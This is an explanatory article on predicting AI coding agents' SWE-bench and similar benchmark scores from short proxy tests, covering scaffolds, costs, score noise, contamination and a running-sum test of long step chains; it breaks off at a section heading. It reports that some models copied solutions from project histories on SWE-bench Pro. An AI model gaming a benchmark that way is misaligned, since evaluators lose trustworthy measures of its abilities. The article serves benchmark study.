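# Predicting how AI agents score on long software-engineering benchmarks from short tests of narrow skills

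## What is being predicted, and from what

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a command line. To find out how well an agent can program, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. One widely used benchmark is SWE-bench, whose tasks are to fix real bugs in open-source software. A full run can take days and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so several research groups have tried to predict the score from short tests that cost a few dollars or less.

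Many of these short tests look nothing like software repair. One might measure whether a model can carry out hundreds of trivial steps without an error, another whether it changes its approach when the usual one stops working. Whether these narrow skills predict performance on the long task has to be tested, and that requires a clear understanding of what the long task involves.

### Agents and scaffolds

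A language model takes in text and returns text. To edit a file or run a program, it needs additional software called a scaffold, or harness. The scaffold writes the prompt, extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it, and puts the result into the next prompt. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on SWE-bench, it used a deliberately simple scaffold with a prompt, a tool for running shell commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The loop continued until the model submitted its work or filled its context of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

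A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. The gap is smaller for better models, but it remains. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 when a custom scaffold replaced the usual one.

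A short test of the bare model carries no information about the scaffold, the software that will later surround it. Target scores gathered under different scaffolds therefore reflect both the model and the scaffold, which makes them harder to predict. The usual remedy is to hold the scaffold fixed. For example, the SWE-bench maintainers publish a comparison in which every model runs in the same minimal loop with only a command line.

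### One task, from the issue to the hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the public records of 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users report faults or request features there by opening issues, and programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers may merge. From about 90,000 pull requests, the researchers kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, that changed the project's test files, and that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen a large sample of them for unclear issues and unfair tests, and published 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

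One of the 500, django-11099, concerns the web framework Django. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse pointed out that Django checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few other characters. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames ending in one. Grosse suggested the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead.

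The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the whole project as it stood just before the human repair. An evaluator may add practical instructions. For example, the prompt in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the available tools and the token budget, and includes an instruction not to modify the tests. The agent does not see the human repair or the tests used to grade its own repair.

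The agent then has to navigate the project's code. Projects in the original benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. Anthropic describes a typical run on a different task, in which the model listed the project's files, wrote a small script that reproduced the fault, ran it, edited the source code and ran the script again. It submitted after 12 steps. Other tasks took the same model more than 100 turns.

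The agent submits a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how. In the human patch for the Django issue, the developers kept the opening `^`, which behaves the same as `\A` here, and replaced the closing `$` with `\Z`. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would have written different characters with the same effect, and its patch should still pass, because grading depends on how the repaired program behaves.

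To mark the patch, the evaluator applies it to the project and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check that the fault is gone. For Django, such a test would give the validator a username ending in a line break and pass only if the validator rejects it. In the algebra library SymPy, where a function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, the test is a single line that checks whether the function returns the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the repair, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

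The agent can't see the tests, so its patch can pass a script the agent wrote and still fail them. Anthropic saw this often, sometimes because the model had fixed a symptom but not the cause.

None of this would keep a professional busy for long. Brand and Denain report that, by the estimates of OpenAI's annotators, 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour. The tasks are long in a different sense: the agent must get through dozens of dependent steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. (The best scores climbed from 40% to over 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the Center for AI Safety has moved its public dashboard to a harder successor, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.)

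### What a run costs

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running one item from each of 23 benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four of the benchmarks require an agent, and the other 19 consist of self-contained questions that the model answers in a single response. The table shows the cost of a full run for seven of the 23, calculated by multiplying the cost per item by the number of items.

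| Benchmark | What the model does | Items | Cost per item | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent repairs a fault | 500 | $1.19 | $595 |
| SWT-Bench | Agent writes tests that expose a fault | 430 | $0.98 | $421 |
| GAIA | Agent answers questions by browsing and using tools | 165 | $0.38 | $63 |
| MMLU | Single answer, general knowledge | 28,084 | $0.006 | $169 |
| LiveCodeBench | Single answer, programming problem | 2,870 | $0.051 | $146 |
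| IFEval | Single answer, following instructions | 541 | $0.006 | $3.25 |
| HumanEval | Single answer, short function | 164 | $0.004 | $0.66 |

Twelve of the 19 single-answer tests cost a cent or less per question, so one SWE-bench Verified task costs as much as a hundred or more of their questions. The saving disappears if one runs every question in a test. A full run of MMLU, for example, costs more than a full run of GAIA. A cheap prediction therefore needs a small number of cheap questions. A hundred questions at a cent each cost $1, while the full target benchmark costs $595.

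The $595 covers only one attempt at each task. An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so careful evaluators run each task several times, and five attempts at every task would cost $2,975. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) reports that a full evaluation on an agent benchmark regularly costs more than $2,000. Each task also needs its own isolated computing environment with the right software installed, whereas most single-answer tests need only a connection to the model.

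### A prediction with invented numbers

Suppose some researchers suspect that agents fail at SWE-bench partly because they keep trying an approach after it has stopped working. The ability to change course would then be a precursor skill, a narrow ability thought to be needed for success on a longer and more complex task. The researchers write a short game in which a winning move suddenly stops working, and record how well each model adjusts. This game is their proxy test, a short, cheap test whose score they use to predict the score on a more expensive target benchmark, in this case SWE-bench Verified.

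The researchers have six models with known scores on both the short tests and the long benchmark. They use four as calibration models to work out how the two scores relate, then check the result on the other two, the held-out models. The scores here are made up for illustration.

| Model | Role | Proxy score | Predicted target score | Actual target score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calibration | 20 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
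| B | Calibration | 40 | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| C | Calibration | 60 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| D | Calibration | 80 | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| E | Held out | 70 | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| F | Held out | 30 | 35 | 37 | 2 |

The straight line that best fits the calibration models, A to D, is predicted score = 20 + 0.5 × proxy score. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores, is 2 percentage points for the calibration models and 3 for the held-out ones. The held-out error is the relevant measure of accuracy because the researchers fitted the line to A to D, and a line usually fits the data used to choose it better than it fits new data.

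Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For models A to D, it is 0.98. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, so it depends only on their order. Here it is 1 because the four models rank in the same order on the proxy test and the target.

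Correlation and error measure different things. Adding 20 points to every prediction in the table would leave both correlations unchanged but raise the mean absolute error to about 20. Conversely, if every model scores between 70% and 76%, guessing 73% for all of them is never off by more than 3 points but doesn't help identify the best model. A sensible first check on any published error is therefore to compare it with the error of a simple guess. For 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified, Johnson and Helm guessed each system's score by averaging the scores of systems built on other model families, which gave an error of 13.9 points. An error of 5 points would be a large improvement on that guess, but it would be worthless for a set of systems whose scores all lie within 5 points of each other.

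### Who wants such predictions

Developers want these predictions during training, to learn which checkpoints (copies of the model saved as it trains) are becoming good agents. At the prices above, full runs on 20 checkpoints would cost $11,900, while asking each checkpoint a hundred one-cent questions would cost $20 in total. Song and colleagues propose this use, as well as screening candidate models before a full run. However, their evidence comes from 14 finished models, and they warn that the error may grow for a model unlike those used in calibration, as a half-trained checkpoint could well be.

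Safety evaluators worry instead that a model may become able to do dangerous things on its own before anyone notices. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, which called for evaluations before, during and after training. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues share this concern in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They argue that realistic long tasks may be the best guide to what an autonomous agent can do, but are expensive to create, run and compare with human performance. A cheap test whose scores correlated with the dangerous ability could give early warning.

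Developers and safety evaluators need different things from a prediction. A developer choosing between checkpoints can use estimates that are all 10 points too low, because the order is still right. But a safety evaluator who relies on the same estimates could fail to notice that a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

### Three routes to a prediction

Brown and colleagues hypothesized which skills long tasks require, wrote new, small tests of those skills, and checked whether scores on the tests correlated with SWE-bench scores. One test, of adaptability, had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, though the predictions of SWE-bench scores had wide error bars. Purpose-built tests are attractive because they come with an explanation for the correlation, which further experiments can confirm or refute.

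Statistical selection needs no such hypothesis. From the thousands of questions in their 19 single-answer tests, Song and colleagues selected the hundred or so whose results best tracked the target across the calibration models. This method can find useful questions that nobody would have thought to choose, but with thousands of candidates and only 14 models, some questions will track the target by chance. Johnson and Helm use a test closer to the target. They run a new system on as few as one SWE-bench Verified task and compare the record of its actions with stored records from other systems. This cut the error to about 8 points, from about 13 for a standard statistical estimate based on whether the system passed the task. Their method reduces the number of tasks to run but still requires setting up the full agent environment.

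The remaining method multiplies the success rates for each stage of a task. Suppose an agent finds the right file in 90% of attempts, writes a correct edit in 80% of those, and avoids breaking anything else in 95% of the attempts that get that far. Its chance of resolving the task is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%. This calculation needs no calibration models, which makes it appealing for tasks that no model has yet completed. The result is exact if each rate is measured on attempts that passed the earlier stages. Testing each stage separately in a short exercise takes less work, but the result is then right only if agents do as well at a stage they reached themselves as they do from a clean setup. The calculation also leaves out agents going back to fix earlier mistakes.

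## Choosing the target score

A prediction is only as good as the score it is fitted to. If a faulty test makes every agent fail a task, even a perfect prediction of the benchmark score will reflect that fault as if it were a lack of skill. If a score varies by two points between runs, no method can reliably predict a single run's score to within less than two points. Researchers therefore need to examine the target score before they write short tests.

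### Fixing the setup

Two published scores on SWE-bench Verified may not measure the same thing. Some of the 500 tasks don't work reliably on every evaluator's machines, so OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI runs 484. These omissions barely matter, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks would move GPT-5 mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. Changes to the rest of the setup matter more. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits and re-ran the most important models, and their scores rose significantly. Researchers therefore shouldn't mix calibration scores from before and after the upgrade.

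Two models can score far apart under one scaffold and about the same under another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified under two scaffolds, ten times for each setup. Under their own minimal scaffold, Mistral's Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of the tasks and a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B resolved 31.4%. Under R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train the Qwen version, they resolved 34.9% and 34.4%. A proxy test that runs the models without a scaffold gives each model only one score, so it can't predict both the 32-point gap and the half-point gap.

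In other comparisons, the scaffold also affected scores, by varying amounts. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, CAIS measured GPT-5.4-nano at 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while the full-size GPT-5.4 gained only 4 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment by Lewis on 169 Verified tasks with a tight context limit, in which changing only how the scaffold managed context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. The paper also cites a comparison of seven models under three scaffolds, on samples of 30 tasks, in which the scaffold affected cost far more than success.

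The budget is the limit on an agent's tokens, time or money. If it is tight, an agent can fail a task just because it works slowly. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task, not counting text the model re-reads from a cache, and has seen agents reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as endless loops. A model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning it does before it acts, also needs to stay fixed. Researchers can then use the same task list, scaffold, budget and number of runs for all calibration and held-out models.

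### How noisy one score is

Suppose an agent resolves 75% of 500 tasks in one run. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points.

A 95% interval then runs from about 71% to 79%. This is the right interval for predicting how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, because it covers chance variation both in which tasks entered the benchmark and in the single run. It may be too narrow, because the tasks are not independent. Brand and Denain note that nearly half come from Django, so an agent that knows Django well does better on many tasks at once.

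For predicting the score on these same 500 tasks, 1.9 points overstates the uncertainty, because the tasks are fixed and only random variation between runs remains. For Devstral-2 at 63.5%, the formula gives 2.2 points, but the scores from ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1. Across their 12 setups, Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

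The formula also overstates the noise when researchers compare two agents on the same tasks. Say agent A resolves 390 tasks (78%) and agent B resolves 375 (75%). If each agent had its own random set of tasks, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.7 points. On shared tasks, most results are the same for both agents and cancel out. If A alone resolves 40 tasks and B alone resolves 25, the standard error is √(65 − 15²/500) / 500, or 1.6 points.

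Run-to-run noise persists even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next token, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which token ranks highest. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two such runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and resolved the task.

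At the median noise level, detecting a real 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. At $595 a run, the price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, nine runs cost $5,355 per agent and 36 cost $21,420. Extra runs reduce only the error from random variation between runs, so reducing the error from task selection requires more tasks.

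### What noise does to a correlation

Noise in either test makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The size of the effect depends on each test's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. A reliability of 1 means no noise. The attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy reliability × target reliability).

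For example, suppose a group of models has target scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points. Noise accounts for 1.5²/3², or 25%, of the variance, so the target's reliability is 0.75. If the proxy's reliability is 0.80 and the true correlation is 0.90, the expected observed correlation is 0.90 × √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.70. With the same noise but a standard deviation of 15 points between models, the expected correlation is about 0.80.

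Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the target score's reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would be if the target had no noise. With a handful of models, this estimate is unstable and can even exceed 1. Anyone who uses the prediction will also be checking it against a noisy target, which the corrected correlation doesn't describe.

The formula assumes that errors are random and that errors on the proxy are unrelated to errors on the target. A broken test that always rejects the same correct patch adds no random noise, so the score can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Memorised answers can make the errors on the two tests related. If a model has seen the questions of both a public proxy test and the target during training, both scores go up, and the observed correlation may be too high. Both broken tests and memorised answers affect SWE-bench Verified.

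### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling, so it no longer separates them. Verified was close to saturated by early 2026. The directory There's An AI For That lists seven models, with dates from November 2025 to May 2026, that score between 80.0% and 80.9%. This range is smaller than the median run-to-run standard deviation, and the setups also differ because each developer tested its own model. A few models then scored well above this group. AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026) reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 88.7% for GPT-5.5 and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

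OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores by then. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demand a detail that the issue never mentions. One set of tests for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.
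- In 26 tasks, the tests check for extra features. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- The other seven have miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full benchmark, still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. If passing those tasks required inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Lucky guesses may explain some of these passes, and some of the tasks may be easier than the reviewers thought.

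Memory probably explains others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify, but the model's written reasoning included a note that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only the identifier for django-11099, the username fault described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash recited the issue and the repair, including the correct `\Z`.

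This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, and it advised other developers to stop reporting the score. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, adds that for models scoring near 80%, the benchmark partly measures how well they can guess what to name a function.

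Memorisation is the worse fault for a proxy because its extent can differ between models. Remembering Django's release notes can raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified but not on a newly written game, so a proxy based on that game will predict too low a score for that model. Verified remains usable for older and smaller models, whose scores differ by tens of points, but a 1-point difference between two leading models carries almost no information.

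### Longer tasks and newer benchmarks

Verified is also a doubtful choice for studying long tasks. Most of its tasks would take a person little time, and annotators expected only three to take more than four hours. For the tasks they estimated at under 15 minutes, the human fix changes five lines on average. These estimates may be too low, since engineers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of those tasks. Even so, an accurate prediction of the Verified score is evidence about small fixes that take an agent many turns, and little evidence about projects that take a person days.

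Three newer benchmarks have larger tasks. In the table, the task size for SWE-bench Pro comes from devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*. The details of DeepSWE come from *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Datacurve, which built the benchmark. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the third.

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | Multi-step SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 in the public set | 113 | 69, with 574 steps in total |
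| Typical size | 107 changed lines in about 4 files | 668 lines in the model solution | 5 to 15 steps, with 2 to 4 hours of agent time for each |
| Source of tasks | Past changes to real projects | Written for the benchmark | Specifications and histories of real projects |
| Grading | Tests based on the original change | New tests of the program's behaviour | Separate checks after every step |
| Best score | 80.3% | 70% (June 2026) | 18.5% (November 2026) |

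SWE-bench Pro has the best-documented faults. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. An agent-led review judged 200 of these broken and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

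Benchmark tests can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because the benchmark's makers had copied them from a version of the project whose mistake was later fixed. Datacurve tried to measure how often such errors affect results. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve ran ten model setups three times on each of 60 tasks, 30 chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and had a language model judge every patch. The SWE-bench Pro tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

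Errors of that size would narrow the gaps between agents' scores. If the error rates were the same for every model, an agent whose patches were right 60% of the time would score 0.60 × 76% + 0.40 × 8.5%, or 49%, and one that was right 50% of the time would score 42%. A real gap of 10 points would shrink to about 7. But a perfect agent would then score only 76%, and the best agent has reached 80.3%, so the rates can't be the same for all models and tasks. Datacurve also has an interest in the result. Its audit measures disagreement between the tests and an AI judge, and the judge may be wrong.

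DeepSWE avoids several of these problems. Its tasks come from 91 projects and are new, so there are no published fixes for models to memorise. According to Epoch AI, every model on the leaderboard uses the same scaffold and attempts every task four times. Timeouts count as failures, but faults in the evaluator's infrastructure don't. The scores are also well spread. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shows the June 20 leaderboard, with Claude Fable 5 at 70% and GPT-5.5 at 67%. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 5% on an earlier version.

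The benchmark is noisy and expensive to run. At a score of 70%, one run of its 113 tasks has a standard error of 4.3 points. Claude Fable 5 cost $21.63 per task, or $2,444 for one run and $9,777 for four. Shi also acknowledges that the benchmark has too little bug-finding and restructuring of existing code, so it isn't a direct substitute for Verified.

Multi-step SWE comes closest to long work in the ordinary sense. Like SWE-Milestone and a few other recent benchmarks, it makes an agent build on its own earlier code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language from its specification, then updates it to version 5.5, one release at a time. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. The ranking is uncertain because there are so few successes.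 The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 11.6% to 25.7%, and the interval for Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 17.8%, is almost the same.

The share of individual steps passed is a better target to predict than the share of whole tasks passed. It ranges from 13.9% for Grok 4.7 to 56.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it separates the weaker models, nearly all of which fail at whole tasks. Time limits seem to distort the results little, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. The scaffold is a bigger concern, because Zeng and colleagues ran different models in different scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. They also can't rule out memorisation, because the tasks follow the histories of public projects.

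For leading models, DeepSWE currently looks like the best target of the three because it has one scaffold, repeated runs, a wide spread of scores and the fewest known grading errors. For claims about work lasting many hours, steps passed on Multi-step SWE would be a better target, provided researchers re-run the models in one scaffold.

### Passing the tests and doing useful work

All these benchmarks grade code with automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to maintain. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their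 own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that patches like these needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original developers had taken.

That was a small sample from two projects with high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used Verified itself. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before and approved 68% of them, so METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline. Even then, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. The agents had only one attempt and no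 feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The gap between tests passed and useful work varies by model. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. A proxy that ranks models well by tests passed may therefore rank them less well by useful work.

A proxy that correlates highly with the benchmark may correlate less well with useful work. If the proxy has a correlation of *a* with the benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of *b* with useful work, the correlation between the proxy and useful work can be anywhere in the range *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). Brown and colleagues' adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. If SWE-bench had a correlation of 0.80 with useful work (an invented figure), the test's correlation with useful work could be as high as 0.95 or as low as 0.57. To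 measure it, researchers would have to compare proxy scores directly with maintainers' decisions, on many more than five models.

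## Building a test of chaining many simple steps

An agent fixing a software bug can take more than a hundred turns, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Carrying out many simple steps in a row without a mistake is therefore a plausible precursor skill. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this skill in which the hardest operation is adding small whole numbers.

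### The running-sum test

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between -99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of these words, called keys. It has to look up their numbers, add them to a running total that starts at 0, and reply with the new total.

The design separates execution from planning and knowledge. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. An agent choosing a flight, for example, has to decide to compare times, baggage rules and prices before it looks anything up. In the running-sum test, the keys provide the plan and the dictionary provides all the knowledge needed, so a wrong total can come only from a bad lookup, a bad addition, losing track of the running total or a badly formatted answer.

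The example below uses words and values from the original prompt, where alarm is 88, coach -31, doubt -64, cable -32, blind 68 and fault -19. The third turn and the model's answers are invented.

| Turn | Keys | Sum of the two values | Correct total | Model's answer | Update correct? | No mistake so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 57 | 57 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | doubt, cable | -96 | -39 | -49 | No | No |
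| 3 | blind, fault | 49 | 10 | 0 | Yes | No |

In turn 3 the model adds 49 correctly, but to its own wrong total. An update like this counts as correct under step accuracy, which is the share of single steps a model carries out correctly, whatever total it started from. With two keys per turn, only the total at the end of the turn is visible, so the researchers score the whole turn and call the result turn accuracy. In this example, turn accuracy is two out of three.

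Task accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of runs that contain no mistake up to a given step. This run counts as a success after turn 1 and as a failure from turn 2 on. Turn complexity, written K, is the number of steps in each turn, here 2. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a set level, usually 50%. It counts steps, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

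### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model carries out every step correctly with probability *p*. Its chance of getting *H* steps right in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting that equal to the chosen success level *s* and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

*p*^*H* = *s*, so *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

At *s* = 0.5, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of -0.6931 / -0.01005, or 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693 steps. When *p* is close to 1, the formula is nearly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Models with these two step accuracies would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, although one has a horizon ten times as long as the other's.

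The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects its errors, so a single error ruins the task. The real horizon is shorter than the formula predicts if accuracy declines during a run, and longer if the model can notice and undo its errors.

The assumption that models don't correct their own mistakes fits written arithmetic fairly well. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest, and models rarely recovered after a wrong first answer. The assumption fits software repair much less well, because an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again.

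Constant accuracy is harder to check, because the share of flawless runs falls steadily even when the error rate is constant. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, therefore measures the hazard, the error rate at each step among runs with no earlier errors. The formula requires a flat hazard. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter, add two numbers, copy two codes and flag the record if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. The hazard for flagging duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that, partly because records repeated after the longest gaps could only appear late. A single horizon length for the whole ledger would have hidden the difference between these two skills.

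Assuming constant accuracy can overestimate or underestimate how often agents succeed on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% (0.758⁴) that the formula predicts. The average over ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% that the same calculation gives.

### What the 2025 experiments found

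Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs with one key per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of 95.5% would give a horizon of 15, so first-step accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy over the rest of the run.

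Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step. The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers over long runs and at adding pairs of numbers. When they had to add supplied numbers to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of a total while doing something else.

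Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the formula's first assumption. The cause could be the growing length of the history or the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history with no errors, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones.

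Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. That training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern in the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made the models work out each new turn more independently. Prompting Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and prompting models to check their earlier totals did not fully remove it.

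Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could handle in one turn. In this experiment, each model received many keys at once, and its score was the largest number of keys for which it still gave the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than six steps. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

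These results are not comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because they use an 80% threshold and a single turn. Under the formula with *s* = 0.8, they imply step accuracies of 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This gap of 0.04 percentage points produces a fivefold difference in length.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published results from this exact test for the leading 2026 models, so the more recent evidence comes from related tests.

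### Errors that breed errors

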